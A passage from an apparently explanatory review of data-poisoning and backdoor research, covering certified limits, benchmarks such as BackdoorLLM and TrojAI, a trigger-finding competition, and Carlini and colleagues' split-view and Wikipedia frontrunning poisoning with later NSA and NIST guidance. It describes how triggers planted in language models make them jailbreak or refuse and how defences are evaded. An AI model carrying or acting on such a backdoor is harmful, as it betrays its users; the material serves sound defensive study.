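Training looks for the model with the lowest total loss, so the trained model's total cannot exceed the worst-case total of any fixed model. Any fixed model therefore gives a valid limit, and Steinhardt and colleagues searched for one that made the limit as low as possible. For instance, if a fixed model has an average loss of 0.03 on clean data and a loss of at most 0.2 on any permitted example, then 30% poison gives a limit of 0.03 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.09. An SVM's loss is at least 1 for each example it gets wrong, so the trained model misclassifies at most 9% of the clean examples.

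The limit is approximate and assumes that the training data resemble the data the model will later be used on, and that the filter doesn't remove important clean examples. The method also needs a clean dataset and a model whose training problem has no suboptimal local minima, which rules out neural networks. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore recommend it for judging a defence at the design stage, not as a guarantee for a system in use.

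In the first experiments, the defender had an ideal filter that used the true average of each class. On two image datasets, one of handwritten 1s and 7s and one of dogs and fish, no attack tested pushed the error rate above 4%, even with 30% poison. The calculated limits were 7% and 10%. Film reviews from IMDB were much easier to attack. The 25,000 reviews contain almost 90,000 distinct words, most of them irrelevant to whether a review is favourable, so the filter placed few restrictions on the attacker. With 3% poison, or 750 reviews, the error rate rose from 12% to 23%.

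A real filter has to estimate the averages from data that may already contain poison. With up to 5% poison, the image datasets were still safe. With 30%, the error rate reached 40% on the digit dataset and 22% on the dog and fish dataset, because the poison had distorted the averages the filter used.

A year later, the same three researchers tested five common sanitisation defences in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018). These defences look for anomalous examples using measures such as distance from the class average, distance from the nearest neighbours and how badly a model fits the example. They stopped earlier attacks that didn't take them into account, but failed on both text datasets against attacks designed to evade them.

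| Dataset | Filter | Poison added | Error rate before | Error rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 1 and 7 | Ideal (2017) | 30% | 1% | at most 4% |
| Digits 1 and 7 | Estimated from poisoned data (2017) | 30% | 1% | 40% |
| Dogs and fish | Estimated from poisoned data (2017) | 30% | 1% | 22% |
| IMDB reviews | Ideal (2017) | 3% | 12% | 23% |
| IMDB reviews | Common defences (2018) | 3% | 12% | 29% |
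| Enron emails (spam) | Common defences (2018) | 3% | 3% | 24% |

The Enron training set has 4,137 emails, so 3% is about 124 messages. All five defences assume in some form that harmful examples look anomalous. That assumption failed because poison can do a lot of damage without looking anomalous.

The second paper overturns less of the first than its title suggests. The first had already shown that IMDB was vulnerable and that filters weaken when they learn from poisoned data, and Koh and colleagues say that their results agree with the earlier limits. The second paper did cast doubt on methods that defenders actually used, which would have seemed to work if tested only on older attacks. Both papers assume an attacker who knows the clean training data, so the error rates describe a worst case that few outsiders could bring about.

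### Comparing attacks under the same conditions

A defence can also look strong because the attack used to test it is weak. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) compared image-classifier attacks described as leaving labels correct. They first recreated four attacks in settings close to the original papers', then changed one condition at a time, and finally ran six attacks on a common benchmark. They averaged most results over 100 trials with randomly chosen images and classes, whereas some of the original papers had used between 10 and 50 trials, and two had mostly or always used the same pair of classes.

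The benchmark has two parts, and 1% of the training data is poisoned in each. In the first, the developer takes a network trained on other images and trains only its last layer on 2,500 new images, 25 of them poisoned. In the second, the developer trains a network from scratch on the full CIFAR-10 dataset with 500 poisoned images.

| Attack | Success in settings like the original | Last layer only, attacker knows the network | Last layer only, attacker does not know it | From scratch |
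|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature Collision | 92% | 22% | 7% | 1.3% |
| Convex Polytope | 88% | 33% | 7% | 0.7% |
| Clean Label Backdoor | 86% | 5% | 6.5% | 1.0% |
| Hidden Trigger Backdoor | 69% | 10% | 9.5% | 2.7% |
| Bullseye Polytope | – | 85% | 8.5% | 2.3% |
| Witches' Brew | – | – | – | 26.0% |

Many developers randomly flip and crop their training images to improve accuracy, not to defend against poisoning. This alone cut the success rate of Feature Collision from 92% to 51% and of Convex Polytope from 88% to 19%. Researchers who test a defence without these routine steps may be solving a problem that most developers do not have.

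Spectral signatures mostly failed to detect the Hidden Trigger Backdoor attack. The attack succeeded at most 10% of the time in this benchmark, so missing it would have done a defender little harm under these conditions. The benchmark allowed smaller changes to each image and fewer poisoned images than the attack's inventors had used. Schwarzschild and colleagues caution that some newer attacks are a real concern. On TinyImageNet, a dataset with more classes, Bullseye Polytope succeeded every time when the attacker knew the network, and 44% of the time against networks trained from scratch.

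### Comparing defences

Wu and colleagues' benchmark sets 12 backdoor attacks against 16 defences on four image datasets and four types of network, with between 0.1% and 10% poison. It contains 11,492 pairings. One of its measures combines the benefit and the cost of a defence:

score = (drop in attack success − drop in clean accuracy + 1) / 2,

where an increase in either counts as a drop of zero. If a defence lowers attack success from 95% to 5% and clean accuracy from 93% to 90%, its score is (0.90 − 0.03 + 1) / 2 = 0.935. A defence that does nothing scores 0.5, so a score of 0.6 is worse than it looks.

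With 5% of the training data poisoned and a common type of network, most defences weakened the backdoors without much loss of accuracy. Nearly all dealt easily with the *BadNets* attack. They did much worse against Blended, another 2017 attack, and most did worse on Tiny ImageNet than on the three easier datasets.

The effect of adding more poison depended on the defence. Against spectral signatures and activation clustering, attack success usually rose with the amount of poison because these filters missed more of it. Against fine-pruning, *Neural Cleanse* and two other defences that retrain the model on clean data, attack success rose at first and then fell sharply. In one case that Wu and colleagues examined, a model trained with 5% poison already classified 99% of the clean retraining images correctly, so retraining hardly changed it. With 10% poison, the model classified only 92% correctly,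 and retraining changed it enough to weaken the backdoor. A defender who tests a retraining defence only with large amounts of poison may therefore overestimate how well it works.

After their review, Abad and colleagues tested 16 defences against five attacks, on datasets ranging from handwritten digits to ImageNet-1K, which has over a million photographs. The 2,798 runs in their main count took more than 170 days of computing time. On ImageNet-1K, only a defence called Metasift removed the backdoors and kept reasonable accuracy, between about 66% and 80%. The others left the backdoor working or ruined the model. On CIFAR-100, a smaller dataset, Metasift stopped a backdoor whose poisoned images kept their correct labels, but only by reducing accuracy on clean images to below 10%.

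Spectral signatures usually preserved accuracy in these runs but left the backdoor active, a much worse result than Tran and colleagues had reported on CIFAR-10. Another defence failed against *BadNets*, the simplest attack in the set, which still succeeded 93.8% of the time. Abad and colleagues conclude that a defence that works in hard conditions may fail in easy ones, so testers should include both. This is a practical objection to the argument that defenders need only prepare for the worst case.

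### Benchmarks for language models

In *BackdoorLLM*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2024) made a similar comparison for language models. They fine-tuned Llama 2, a chat model from Meta, so that a trigger would make it either refuse a harmless request (targeted refusal) or comply with a harmful one (jailbreaking). The table gives the average success of five attacks on the 7-billion-parameter version.

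| Defence | Targeted refusal | Jailbreaking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1% | 84.2% |
| Further fine-tuning | 38.0% | 83.8% |
| Storing the parameters less precisely | 81.5% | 83.0% |
| Pruning | 27.2% | 85.7% |
| Changing how the model chooses words | 18.1% | 83.6% |
| CROW | 4.7% | 85.6% |
| CleanGen | 0.1% | 42.2% |

Five of the six defences had practically no effect on jailbreaking. The paper's own comparison makes them look a little better because it gives the average without a defence as 96.1%, while the jailbreaking results elsewhere in the paper average 84.2%. The five figures behind the 96.1% are probably a copying error, because they are identical to the paper's results for sentiment classification.

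Li and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning weakens the model's safety training, which would make jailbreaking easier and cancel out any benefit. Even an unpoisoned copy of the model complied with 26% of the harmful requests when they contained a trigger, so the 42.2% for CleanGen, which replaces suspicious words as the model writes, should be compared with 26% rather than zero. CROW did almost as well as CleanGen on refusal, so a researcher who had tested only refusal would have had almost as much reason to recommend it.

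*BackdoorLLM* compares defences on a few attacks, while *PoisonForge* (2026) focuses on measuring attacks. It fine-tunes 12 language models on 1,000 ordinary examples mixed with ten poisoned ones. Besides attack success, it measures spillover, which is how often the planted behaviour appears on requests the attacker did not target. This figure is useful to defenders because a backdoor with a lot of spillover may show up in ordinary testing.

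### TrojAI

In the benchmarks above, researchers could adjust a defence until it did well on the published tests. The TrojAI programme, which began in 2020 and lasted several years, used hidden tests instead. It was run by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies. Teams from universities and companies submitted detectors, and NIST ran them on poisoned and clean models that the teams had not seen. NIST also published practice datasets and a leaderboard. The tests started with image classifiers and later covered text models, game-playing agents and large language models. From 2022, the teams also tried to remove backdoors.

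TrojAI dealt with finished models, on the reasoning that many organisations get their models from someone else and never see the training data. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main approaches to detection. Some teams looked for statistical oddities in a model's parameters. This was quick and worked best on small models when the team had similar models for comparison, but in large models the oddities became too faint to notice. Other teams used trigger inversion, which takes much more computing power. Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the most successful approach, especially as the models grew.

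Detectors that worked on images often failed on text until their designers had done a lot more work on them. No team could be certain it had removed a backdoor completely. Reese and colleagues are most pessimistic about language models, which they call a "security crisis", and they consider traditional detection methods obsolete for these models. That seems too sweeping, because BAIT and Microsoft's scanner found most of the backdoors in their tests. However, those backdoors mostly had fixed responses, and the final report's greater concern is triggers such as an abstract idea or the course of a conversation, which neither scanner was built to find.

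The teams also found "natural trojans", weaknesses that nobody planted. For example, a model trained on photographs in which cows always stand on grass may learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow. An attacker can exploit such a shortcut much like a backdoor. A scanner that flags it has detected a real fault, but the model's owner may wrongly conclude that someone poisoned the data.

### A competition to find backdoors

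In 2024, Javier Rando and colleagues held a public competition at SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. They poisoned the safety training of five copies of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, with a different trigger for each. The trigger made the model comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. Participants received all five models and another model that rated how harmful an answer was. For each poisoned model, they had to find a piece of text that would make it comply when added to any harmful request.

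According to the organisers' report, *Finding Universal Jailbreak Backdoors in Aligned LLMs*, the best entries were almost as effective as the planted triggers, but none surpassed them. Several participants compared the five models and looked for tokens that the models represented differently. This worked because all five models had the same origin and differed mainly in how they were poisoned.

An ordinary defender would have less information than the competition's participants, who knew that every model had a backdoor and what it did, and could compare each model with four closely related ones. TrojAI's detectors instead had to decide whether a model was poisoned at all. The competition therefore shows that skilled people can often recover a trigger once they know one exists, which would help an investigator more than someone who routinely checks downloaded models.

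### Two theoretical limits

Some defences fail because no defence could succeed with the information available. Jagielski, Severi and colleagues proved a result of this kind in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020). The attacker in this setting wants the model to fail on one group of similar inputs, such as photographs of a single rare plant, and work normally on everything else.

Suppose the plant identification app from the first section has 10,000 training photographs, of which 20 show a certain rare orchid. An attacker adds 21 more photographs of the orchid, labelled as a common weed. The app now has 21 photographs of the orchid labelled "weed" and 20 labelled "orchid". If it learns each plant's name mainly from photographs of that plant, the other 9,980 don't help it choose between the two labels. The app could be programmed to choose the less common label, but then it would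 be wrong whenever the 21 labels were the genuine ones. Kearns and Li's proof relies on the same kind of ambiguity.

The attack needs few poisoned examples because some groups are always small. If 10,000 photographs show 500 species, at least one species has no more than 20 photographs. The proof covers only learners that treat each group more or less separately, and it assumes that the defender has no other source of information. A botanist could identify the poisoned photographs among the 41 orchid photographs in minutes, but only if someone knew which of the 500 species to check.

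The second limit is that nobody can tell a backdoor from a natural feature without further assumptions about the data, as Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues showed in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023). Take the expense checker that approves any receipt with a certain stamp. If every stamped receipt in its training data is labelled "approved", an attacker may have added the stamps, or the company's auditors may stamp receipts they have already checked. Both cases could produce the same dataset, so no algorithm can distinguish them from the dataset alone. The natural trojans that Reese and colleagues describe are a practical version of this problem.

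Every backdoor detector relies on some assumption about what backdoors or natural data look like, whether or not its designers state it. Khaddaj and colleagues identified such assumptions in existing defences and proposed a different one, that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the training data. They then built a detector and proved that it works when this assumption holds. The assumption could be false for a particular attack, but because it is stated, a tester knows what to check.

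Defence is still worthwhile despite both results. Defenders often have further information, such as a trusted set of examples or a record of where each file came from. Certified defences such as Levine and Feizi's voting method don't need to recognise poison, but the first limit still applies to them, so a prediction that depends on 20 photographs cannot be certified against 21 false ones.

### Who does the research

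Of the 181 defence papers that Abad and colleagues sort by conference, 133 appeared at five AI conferences and 48 at four security conferences. The annual total rose from three in 2020 to 51 in 2023. Papers at security conferences more often consider an adaptive attacker and report attack success, but only about 39% report clean accuracy, compared with 48% at AI conferences. Without clean accuracy, a reader can't tell whether a defence removed the backdoor or broke the model.

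Many researchers work on both attacks and defences, including some who developed both *BadNets* and fine-pruning. Aleksander Mądry co-wrote papers on spectral signatures, backdoors with correct labels and the limits of backdoor detection. Neil Fendley and Ted Staley, who led the review of attacks on language models, also helped to test the TrojAI detectors.

Researchers who develop both attacks and defences can build better defences because they understand how attackers think, but they can also make the test too easy by choosing the attacks themselves. *SCOUT* (2025) introduces three attacks on language models for healthcare and a defence that works against them. It leaves adaptive attackers to future research, so the defence still needs a proper test by another team.

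A common complaint is that the field rewards attacks more than defences. An attack paper needs only one clear success under conditions its authors choose, while a defence has to hold against attacks that nobody has invented yet, and another team may refute it within a year. The available counts do not show whether this has led to too many attack papers. BackdoorBench's software includes 20 attacks and 32 defences, but its developers chose them as representative examples, and Abad and colleagues counted only defences. The complaint is better supported in research on language models, where Li and colleagues could find no public defence software to test against attacks that alter a model's parameters directly or interfere with its step-by-step reasoning.

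Researchers who break defences argue that a broken defence is also a result. After 2018, designers who had read Koh and colleagues had no reason to rely on anomaly filters alone, and they knew which assumption to replace. This argument works for a single paper, but later defenders benefit only if they add the new attack to their own tests, and many do not. The newest of the five attacks that Abad and colleagues found most often in defence papers dates from 2021. More than 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, two small image datasets, and only about a fifth on ImageNet-1K.

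## A weakness reported and repaired: datasets collected from the web

The defences described so far start with data that may already contain poison. Keeping the poison out would be better, but that requires knowing how it could get in, which most attack papers don't cover. Carlini and eight colleagues studied this in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, released in 2023 and presented at a leading security conference in 2024. They found two weaknesses in how large datasets are shared, reported them to the maintainers and proposed repairs. Because neither weakness is in a learning algorithm, the repairs are more like ordinary software fixes than most poisoning defences are.

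### A list of addresses

Many of the largest image datasets are lists of web addresses where the images can be found. LAION-5B, from the non-profit organisation LAION, lists more than five billion addresses, each with a caption. The images would fill several hundred terabytes, and publishing them would raise privacy and copyright problems. Anyone who wants to train on the dataset has to download the images from the original websites.

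The list of addresses stays the same after publication, but the content at those addresses can change. Suppose the makers of the plant identification app publish a list of web addresses for photographs, each labelled with the name of the plant shown. A gardening club hosts 40 of the photographs. The club later disbands and stops paying for its domain name, and someone else registers it. The new owner can replace the photographs with any 40 files, and a developer who downloads the dataset a year later receives those files under the labels that the app's makers checked against the original photographs.

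Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the maintainer and the later user see different content at the same address. They assume an attacker with little money or skill and no inside knowledge, who cannot change a caption or add an address to the list. The attack works only if nobody checks whether the downloaded files are the ones the maintainer saw.

### Ten datasets

The team examined ten datasets, three of celebrities' faces and seven of captioned images. In 2022 they counted the images on expired domains and estimated how many of these an attacker with $1,000 could control. The last column of the table shows whether the maintainers published hashes, which are digital fingerprints of the image files.

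| Dataset | Released | Images | On expired domains | Controllable for $1,000 (at least) | File hashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig (faces) | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | 0.32% | Before the study |
| FaceScrub (faces) | 2014 | 100,000 | 4.51% | 0.61% | Before the study |
| VGG Face (faces) | 2015 | 2.6 million | 3.70% | 0.17% | None |
| CC3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | 0.08% | After the team's notice |
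| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 million | 1.19% | 0.12% | After the team's notice |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | 0.05% | After the team's notice |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | 0.10% | A weaker kind |
| LAION-1B-nolang | 2022 | 1.3 billion | 0.37% | 0.02% | After the team's notice |
| LAION-2B-multi | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.55% | 0.02% | After the team's notice |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | 0.01% | After the team's notice |

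Older datasets tend to be more exposed because more of their domains have expired, but new ones can be vulnerable too. COYO-700M came out while the team was writing the paper, and on the day of its release $1,000 would have bought control of 0.1% of its images. Its makers had spent almost a year collecting image addresses, and some of the domains collected early on had expired by the time of release.

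The study's best-known figure is $60 a year, which at 2023 prices would have been enough to control 0.01% of LAION-400M (about 41,000 images) or COYO-700M (about 75,000). Elsewhere in the paper, the team extends this figure to every dataset they studied. That is hard to reconcile with their estimate for LAION-2B-en, where they say only that $1,000 buys at least 0.01%, so the narrower claim about LAION-400M and COYO-700M is safer.

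An attacker who took over a domain would affect only people who downloaded the dataset afterwards. To find out how many there were, the team acquired six expired domains from each dataset and recorded the requests that arrived. Their server answered every image request with "not found". They also posted a notice on each site offering to return the domain to its former owner, but nobody asked for one back.

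The server received about 15 million requests a month, including some from web crawlers and other visitors who were not downloading these datasets. To exclude those, the team counted a download only if a single computer requested at least 90% of a dataset's images on the team's domains, and if at least half of its requests there were for that dataset. For CC3M, this cut the monthly count from 2,401 computers to 64. Over six months, the team still counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. The true number is probably higher, because the test excluded downloads spread over several computers.

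### Would the poison have worked?

Earlier poisoning experiments on captioned images had assumed that the attacker could also write the captions. To test an attacker who controls only the images, Carlini and colleagues altered images in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it. Each attempt used 1,000 altered images, or 0.00025% of the dataset. They tried ten times to make the model mistake a picture for a particular unrelated object, and succeeded six times. In another ten attempts, they tried to make the safety filter of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, reject a harmless picture, and succeeded nine times.

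Training such a model is expensive, so all 20 attempts shared a single training run. Six successes out of ten in one run is a rough measurement, and the shared dataset contained up to 20,000 altered images, or about 0.005%. Still, even that is less than the 0.01% that $60 would have bought. (The comparison isn't exact, because the experiment used only images with suitable captions.)

To check whether someone had already carried out the attack, the team also searched two datasets for domains that had changed hands and now delivered different images. They found one in CC3M, whose new owner answered every request with an advertisement. In LAION-400M, 183 million images had changed within nine months of the dataset's release, far too many to inspect, so the team checked a few thousand of the domains and found nothing malicious. A search of this kind could easily have missed an attack on a few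 hundred images.

### A copy of Wikipedia

The second weakness affects datasets that store the content itself. Wikipedia doesn't let developers collect its articles with web crawlers and instead publishes regular copies of the whole encyclopedia, called snapshots or dumps. Language model developers have relied heavily on these copies. English Wikipedia supplied more than 75% of the words in the training text of BERT, an influential early language model.

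Anyone can edit Wikipedia, but by the team's figures, volunteers reverse about half of all vandalism within five minutes and 90% within a day. However, if the snapshot process copies an article before a volunteer has corrected it, the false version stays in that snapshot permanently. Vandalism made at a random time would rarely be copied before it was reversed. But the process followed a regular, public routine, and the team found that an outsider could predict fairly closely when it would reach a given article. They named the attack frontrunning poisoning because the attacker acts just before an event that is known to be coming.

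Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker who edited each article once could have placed false content in the snapshot for 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles. They do not expect anyone to achieve this, because Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and blocks offenders. The figure is therefore more useful as the average chance that one false edit ends up in a snapshot. The estimate relies on the best timing, chosen with hindsight, but is cautious in other respects. They assumed the least favourable case for the attacker wherever they were unsure of the timing, and they did not count repeated attempts, which could raise the odds for someone interested in only a few articles.

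The team used 18 months of public edit history to estimate how quickly Wikipedia's editors undo vandalism. Vandalising pages and timing the response would have been the most accurate method, but they considered it unethical. They searched for comments in which editors mentioned undoing a change, so they missed reversals described in other words. They also had to assume that the undone edit was the latest one, which made editors look faster than they were when the vandalism was older. Finally, the history records responses to ordinary vandalism, and volunteers would presumably respond faster to a sudden wave of edits across thousands of articles.

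The team repeated the analysis for 35 other languages and found 22 of them easier to poison than English. The estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Smaller Wikipedias take less time to copy, so an outsider can predict the copying more accurately. These figures are less reliable than the English one, since nobody on the team actively contributed in any of these languages and they had to work out how editors describe a reversal. The figures still matter, because developers of multilingual models often depend more on Wikipedia in languages with less other text.

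### Fingerprints for files

Split-view poisoning has a simple remedy in principle. The maintainer publishes a hash for each image, which is a short code calculated from the file's contents, and downloaders recalculate it and discard any file that does not match. Changing even one pixel changes the hash, and with SHA-256, the method the team recommended, nobody knows how to make a different file with the same hash.

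The team notified the maintainers of all ten datasets and suggested that they add hashes. The maintainers of six did so. PubFig and FaceScrub already had hashes, but these had protected few people because they only help if someone checks them. For each of those two datasets, only one of the six most popular download scripts could do this. The team therefore added a checking option to img2dataset, the free program that made about three quarters of the requests to their server. They also published their own hashes for datasets for which they had the original images or something close to them.

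A hash can show only whether an image has changed since the hash was calculated. If an attacker replaced the image before then, the replacement would pass the check. The scheme also works only if the maintainers are honest and nobody has tampered with the list itself. As a longer-term measure, Carlini and colleagues suggest public logs of the addresses, captions and hashes that a maintainer has distributed, similar to the logs that browsers already use to catch fraudulent website certificates.

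### The price of checking

Websites often resize, crop or compress their images for harmless reasons, and each of these changes alters the hash. The team had kept the original CC3M images from 2018, so they could measure how much of the dataset a strict hash check would have discarded in 2023. Of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million of those matched their original hash.

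A user who checked hashes would therefore have lost 1.8 million available images, or 62%. Most of these were probably harmless, since the team had found no attack on this dataset. The check would have protected the user from an attacker who could have controlled about 2,600 images, a fraction of a per cent of the dataset, for $1,000. Anyone who doubts that such an attacker exists would have little reason to accept that loss.

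A perceptual hash would discard fewer images, because it changes little when someone resizes or recompresses a picture. COYO-700M came with such hashes. But researchers have shown that an attacker can design an image to match another image's perceptual hash, so these hashes detect accidental changes better than deliberate ones. Carlini and colleagues conclude that defending a dataset without losing so much data will require a new idea.

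The conference's reviewers accepted the paper but complained that the attack works only where people have neglected standard protection, and so reveals no flaw in established security methods. The team replied that every large dataset of the past decade lacked this protection. Three more, each with hundreds of millions of images, had appeared without hashes after the paper was public. The reviewers were right that the remedy was old, but a developer in 2022 could not get a protected version of LAION or COYO, and the study gave maintainers a reason to provide one.

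### Harder-to-predict snapshots

For Wikipedia, the team proposed copying the articles in random order, so that an attacker would not know when to act. They also proposed holding each snapshot back for a while and applying any corrections that trusted moderators made in the meantime.

The benefit of a random order is easy to calculate. Volunteers take 2.5 hours on average to remove vandalism. (The average is much longer than the typical five minutes because some vandalism lasts for days.) If the process might copy an article at any moment in a 24-hour period, the chance of catching a false edit is about

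2.5 / 24 ≈ 10.4%,

so the team puts the protection at 89.5%. Oddly, the remaining 10% is higher than the 6.5% they estimated without any defence. The two numbers are not comparable, because 6.5% is a deliberately low estimate of what an attacker could achieve, whereas 10% assumes average conditions. The paper therefore doesn't establish how much a random order would improve matters.

The case for a delay is clearer. If the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, waited a day instead of five minutes before completing a snapshot, volunteers would catch 90% of vandalism in time, rather than 50%. Neither change would stop an attacker who chose rarely visited articles or a language with few moderators, or whose edits looked correct to a human reader.

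The team had no comparable remedy for text collected from the open web, because there is no original version to compare a page with and no moderator to correct it. They suggested that developers could trust a caption only if it appeared with the same image on many websites, but left the details to future research.

### What governments took from the study

In May 2025 the US National Security Agency (NSA) published *AI Data Security*, guidance on protecting training data, with two other US agencies and the cyber security authorities of the UK, Australia and New Zealand. It is meant mainly for organisations that use AI in their daily work, including defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure. Its pages on large web datasets closely follow Carlini and colleagues, using the study's names for both attacks and citing it for the danger and the remedies.

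| Subject | Carlini and colleagues | NSA and partner agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of split-view poisoning | $60 for 0.01% of two datasets | Roughly $1,000 in many cases, sometimes as little as $60 |
| Share of Wikipedia at risk | 6.5%, which bans and limits on editing would probably prevent | As much as 6.5% |
| Hashes | Effective, but cost most of the usable images in one dataset | Maintainers should publish them and users should discard mismatches |
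| Snapshots | Random order, or a delay for review | The same, and users should take only snapshots that a trusted party has verified |
| Text and images from the open web | Agreement between many sites might help | Developers should rely on agreement between many sites |

The agencies repeat the figures but leave out most of the conditions. They do not say that 6.5% is an estimate from old edit records, or that Wikipedia's own rules would probably keep an attacker from reaching it. Omitting the loss of images is more serious, because an organisation that followed the advice on an old dataset could lose more than half of it without warning. The agencies do pass on one limitation, that human moderators may not notice subtle edits.

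The agencies also tell developers to rely on agreement between websites, an idea that Carlini and colleagues raised in a few sentences and did not test. The agencies advise organisations that can't check web-crawled data properly not to use it at all.

Some of the advice is new. The agencies want maintainers to download their own datasets periodically, look for changes, and remove or flag any altered item. This could reduce the number of harmless images that hash checks reject, because a maintainer who finds that a website has merely resized a picture could approve the new version, although the agencies do not make this point. They also want maintainers who publish a dataset to certify, as far as they can, that it contains nothing malicious, and companies that build large models to give similar assurances. They reason that a poisoned dataset also affects people who never download it but build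 on a model that someone else trained with it.

Other parts of the guidance, which do not come from this study, are less well supported by research. The agencies recommend adding clean data to outnumber a small amount of poison. Later that year, the pretraining experiments with 250 documents showed that a model can learn a backdoor however much clean text surrounds the poison. The agencies also recommend removing statistically unusual examples, but they do not mention that researchers evaded common filters of this type in 2018.

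### What has changed since

Hash checking has remained optional. According to the PyPI page for the version of *img2dataset* available in October 2026, the program calculates and stores a SHA-256 hash for every image by default, but compares it with the maintainer's hash only if the user asks. The documentation recommends the comparison to people who want to be "extra safe" and warns that some of the rejected images are still good. Anyone who uses the default settings is as exposed to split-view poisoning as before the study.

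That was partly deliberate. Carlini and colleagues report that LAION-400M's makers made hashes optional because many people prefer an accurate model to a secure one. There is no public count of how many users turn the hash check on.

LAION also used its hashes to find links to suspected images of child sexual abuse. In December 2023 a researcher at the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B contained such links, and LAION withdrew the dataset. Child protection organisations keep lists of hashes of such images. LAION (2024) explains that it had calculated hashes for its own images in early 2023 because of the poisoning study, so it could compare them with the lists without anyone opening a picture. It removed 2,236 links and released a cleaned version in August 2024, with about 5.5 billion entries.

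LAION had filtered the original dataset for illegal material before publishing it, but these links got through. That is a reason for caution about the agencies' proposal that maintainers certify their datasets, because experts had already catalogued this kind of material, and new poison would not be on any list. LAION also names MD5 and SHA1 as its hash methods rather than SHA-256. Both are old, and researchers have produced pairs of different files that share an MD5 or SHA1 hash. Making a file that matches the hash of someone else's existing image is much harder, so the older methods still offer some protection against split-view poisoning.

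Wikimedia has changed its snapshots, but apparently for reasons other than poisoning. In January 2026 it decided to release the output of a new export system and reduce the snapshots from two a month to one, according to *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026), an entry in Wikimedia Phabricator, the Foundation's public task tracker. Another entry, *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML*, gives the new system's purpose as guaranteeing a level of service and retiring the old process. Neither entry mentions poisoning, a random order or a delay for review.

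Halving the number of snapshots gives an attacker fewer opportunities, but a false edit captured in one stays in the latest copy for twice as long. The new system also differs from the one the team studied because it builds its files from a stored record of page changes, according to the design in Wikimedia Phabricator's *Dumps 2.0 Phase I*. The 6.5% estimate may therefore be too high or too low for the new system.

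The old system also remains in place. Wikimedia Foundation's *Wikimedia Downloads* page now directs users to the new files. But in the January discussion, after a user described several projects that depended on the old system's file of current articles, a developer wrote that there was no plan to stop producing it. Wikimedia Enterprise, the Foundation's commercial service, also publishes free snapshots on a fixed monthly date, according to its *Snapshot API* documentation. Wikimedia's researchers acknowledged the weakness before the paper came out, and the Foundation may have added protections that it has not described publicly.

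## What standards bodies and companies take from the research

The NSA and its partner agencies took most of their advice on web datasets from a single paper. New papers appear faster than a security team can read them, so few companies could work directly from the research on every attack. They can instead use catalogues that sort the research into named attacks and list defences against each. EU lawmakers have also included data poisoning in a legal requirement.

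### The NIST taxonomy

In March 2025, NIST published Vassilev and colleagues' taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. Two of its six authors worked at NIST, and the others came from Northeastern University, Cisco and the UK AI Security Institute. The team reviewed the literature, consulted experts and drew on their own research. By their count, more than 11,000 papers on the subject appeared online between 2021 and July 2024, so they did not try to cover everything.

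The taxonomy adapts its classification of poisoning attacks from *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey by Cinà, Grosse and colleagues. Alina Oprea of Northeastern co-wrote the taxonomy, the survey and a 2020 study of attacks on small groups of similar inputs. Some of the taxonomy's definitions therefore come from people who had designed attacks.

Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of training or use, and the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. For predictive systems, which classify or forecast rather than generate text or images, this gives four main classes of poisoning. They list defences for each class and point out problems with them:

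| Class | Main defences | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| Availability attacks | Watching for a fall in accuracy, data sanitisation, training methods that limit the effect of bad examples | Accuracy checks may find the attack only after training |
| Targeted attacks | Access control, data sanitisation, records of where data came from, adding noise during training | No defence can always work when the attack covers a whole group of inputs, and noise can lower accuracy |
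| Backdoors | Data sanitisation, reconstructing the trigger, inspecting the model, certified defences | Most were designed for image classifiers and triggers that never change |
| Model poisoning (changing the model directly) | Rejecting suspicious adjustments, limiting their size | Determined attackers can get around the first, and the second usually lowers accuracy |

They recommend largely the same defences for generative models. They add that people who download web datasets should check hashes, and that poison may be very difficult to find in a large body of training text. They also advise designers to treat the model as an untrusted component. For example, an agent without permission to download programs could not act on the backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted, even if the model produced the command.

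The list of problems is the most useful part of the taxonomy, since the agencies' guidance of May 2025 left out most of the drawbacks. The entries lack numbers, so a company can't use them to compare an attack's poison budget with the share of its own data that comes from the public. For language models, Vassilev and colleagues write only that an attack may need "a relatively small portion of the total dataset". The experiments with 250 documents, published later that year, suggest that a proportion is the wrong measure for some backdoors.

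Each attack in the taxonomy has a code, such as NISTAML.023 for backdoor poisoning. In a presentation of the 2025 edition, Vassilev said the index of codes lets people refer to individual attacks and defences precisely, and should help companies build products that check compliance. But the taxonomy itself is voluntary and sets no requirements, and it does not recommend how much risk an organisation should accept. It is intended as a common language for later standards, and NIST plans to update it every year.

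### BadNets becomes an entry

Backdoors are an example of an attack that moved from a paper into a catalogue. In *BadNets*, the attacker was a dishonest company that trained a customer's road sign classifier.

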